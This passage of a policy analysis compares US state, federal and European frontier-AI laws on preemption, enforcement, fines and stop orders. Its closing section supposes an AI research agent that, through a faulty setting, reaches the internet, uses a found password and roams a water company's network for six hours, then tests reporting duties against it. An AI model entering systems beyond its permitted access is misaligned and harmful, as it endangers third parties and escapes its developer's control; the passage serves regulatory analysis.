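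Europe combines the largest fines with a power to withdraw models. CSIS finds that its rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. But the Commission has had these powers only since August and hasn't yet fined anyone under them. AB 1's evaluators are the most independent, because the developer doesn't choose them. None of the five relies much on leniency for companies that report their own mistakes.

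The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in every row of the table, but weaker in two ways the table doesn't show. Its ban on false statements covers only those a developer knowingly makes in a model report, so a misleading interview or blog post would not violate it. The Act also has no section on whistleblowers, although its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have protected employees and contractors.

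### The federal bargain

Both federal proposals would impose national duties on developers and, in exchange, bar states from imposing certain duties of their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to place a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without offering national safety rules in return. The newer proposals are much narrower, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* still found opposition to the Great American AI Act from industry, civil society and labour.

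| | **Great American AI Act (a draft)** | **FRONTIER Act (a bill)** |
|---|---|---|
| **State laws it displaces** | any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | those imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk |
| **How long** | three years | no end date |
| **What states keep** | general laws, common-law claims, rules on the use of AI | general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protection of children |
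| **Who enforces the federal duties** | federal and state attorneys general | federal and state attorneys general |

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of the FRONTIER Act's clause. But a state could argue from the clause's wording that SB 53 isn't "new", because it has been in force since January 2026, or that a duty to publish a document isn't "substantive". The sponsors plainly intend the clause to cover these laws, but a court would start from the text.

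The FRONTIER Act would probably override AB 1's provisions on evaluators and its one-hour reporting rule. It might leave California's proposed emergency orders and SB 27's limits on AI research alone, because neither is about transparency, audits or incident reports. The Act's own stop-order procedure limits only federal officials, but a court could still find that a state order conflicted with that procedure. The Great American AI Act would block most rules on how developers train models, including SB 27, but only for three years.

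California's lawsuit against OpenAI could continue under either proposal, because unfair-competition and nuisance laws apply to every business. But if the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 53's duties, plaintiffs in similar cases could no longer use a breach of those duties as the unlawful act.

State attorneys general would also gain the power to receive confidential incident reports and to sue for the federal fines, which are far larger than state fines. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says of the earlier draft that this arrangement means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act weakens that claim because any state case has to stop if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file its own suit and settle for very little.

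Trahan's office also compares the draft to the Clean Air Act, but the comparison is less favorable to the draft than it seems. That law mostly lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories and power plants, and California can seek permission to do so for cars. Both AI proposals would instead make the federal rules the most that a state could demand in the areas they cover.

The best argument for the bargain is that catastrophic risks cross state lines, and a developer shouldn't have to satisfy fifty sets of auditors. CSIS argues that state experiments should inform a federal law rather than count as an obstacle to it. Every major duty in the FRONTIER Act appeared earlier in a state law or bill, which supports that view but also suggests what Congress would lose by ending the experiments. California took less than five months to respond to the Hugging Face attack with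 a detailed bill. A national law that let states go further on catastrophic risk, but made them accept the same forms and reports, would preserve most of the savings for developers and let states keep experimenting.

The FRONTIER Act would also bind the federal government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by following the act's procedure. A first order could last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government had to show its evidence, a right Anthropic did not have in June. But courts could review the first order only on constitutional grounds, so an 18-day shutdown could still end before a judge reviewed it. Officials might also avoid the procedure by giving another reason for a restriction, such as espionage.

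The bill has been in House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block models and preempt state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

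### One near miss under three laws

Suppose a very large developer sells a model and also uses it as an agent in its own research. The developer has promised in its safety framework to keep such agents off the open internet, but for 60 days a faulty setting leaves a connection open. On the 58th day the agent finds a password online, enters a water company's network, looks around for six hours and leaves. It changes nothing, hurts nobody and doesn't try to hide. An engineer notices two days later and closes the connection.

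Under SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report this, because nobody was injured and the model didn't deceive its developer. The developer did break its own framework, which could cost it up to $1 million if the Attorney General found out and a court counted one violation. The Attorney General would most likely find out from the engineer, whom California's labour law would protect for reporting the breach. The state could not order the developer to stop using the agent.

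In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The developer could argue that a brief intrusion that damaged nothing wasn't serious. If it did report, the AI Office could demand its records and test the model, and the Commission could require better safeguards. The Commission could fine the developer only if it proved that the developer had breached the AI Act intentionally or negligently. It would have to consider any commitments made under the Code when setting the amount, but the Act doesn't guarantee a lower fine for reporting.

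The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment, and state attorneys general who had signed up would receive the report. If the verifier decided that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the agent only if the intrusion pointed to an imminent catastrophe, and a single quiet intrusion at a water company probably wouldn't.

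The developer would still have a reason to keep quiet. Reporting would reveal that it had broken its framework for 60 days, which carries a maximum fine of $60 million. If it hid the incident for 200 days, the maximum would grow to $260 million, but with a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $52 million. If Congress capped the fine for prompt self-reporters at $30 million, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was above about 12 percent.
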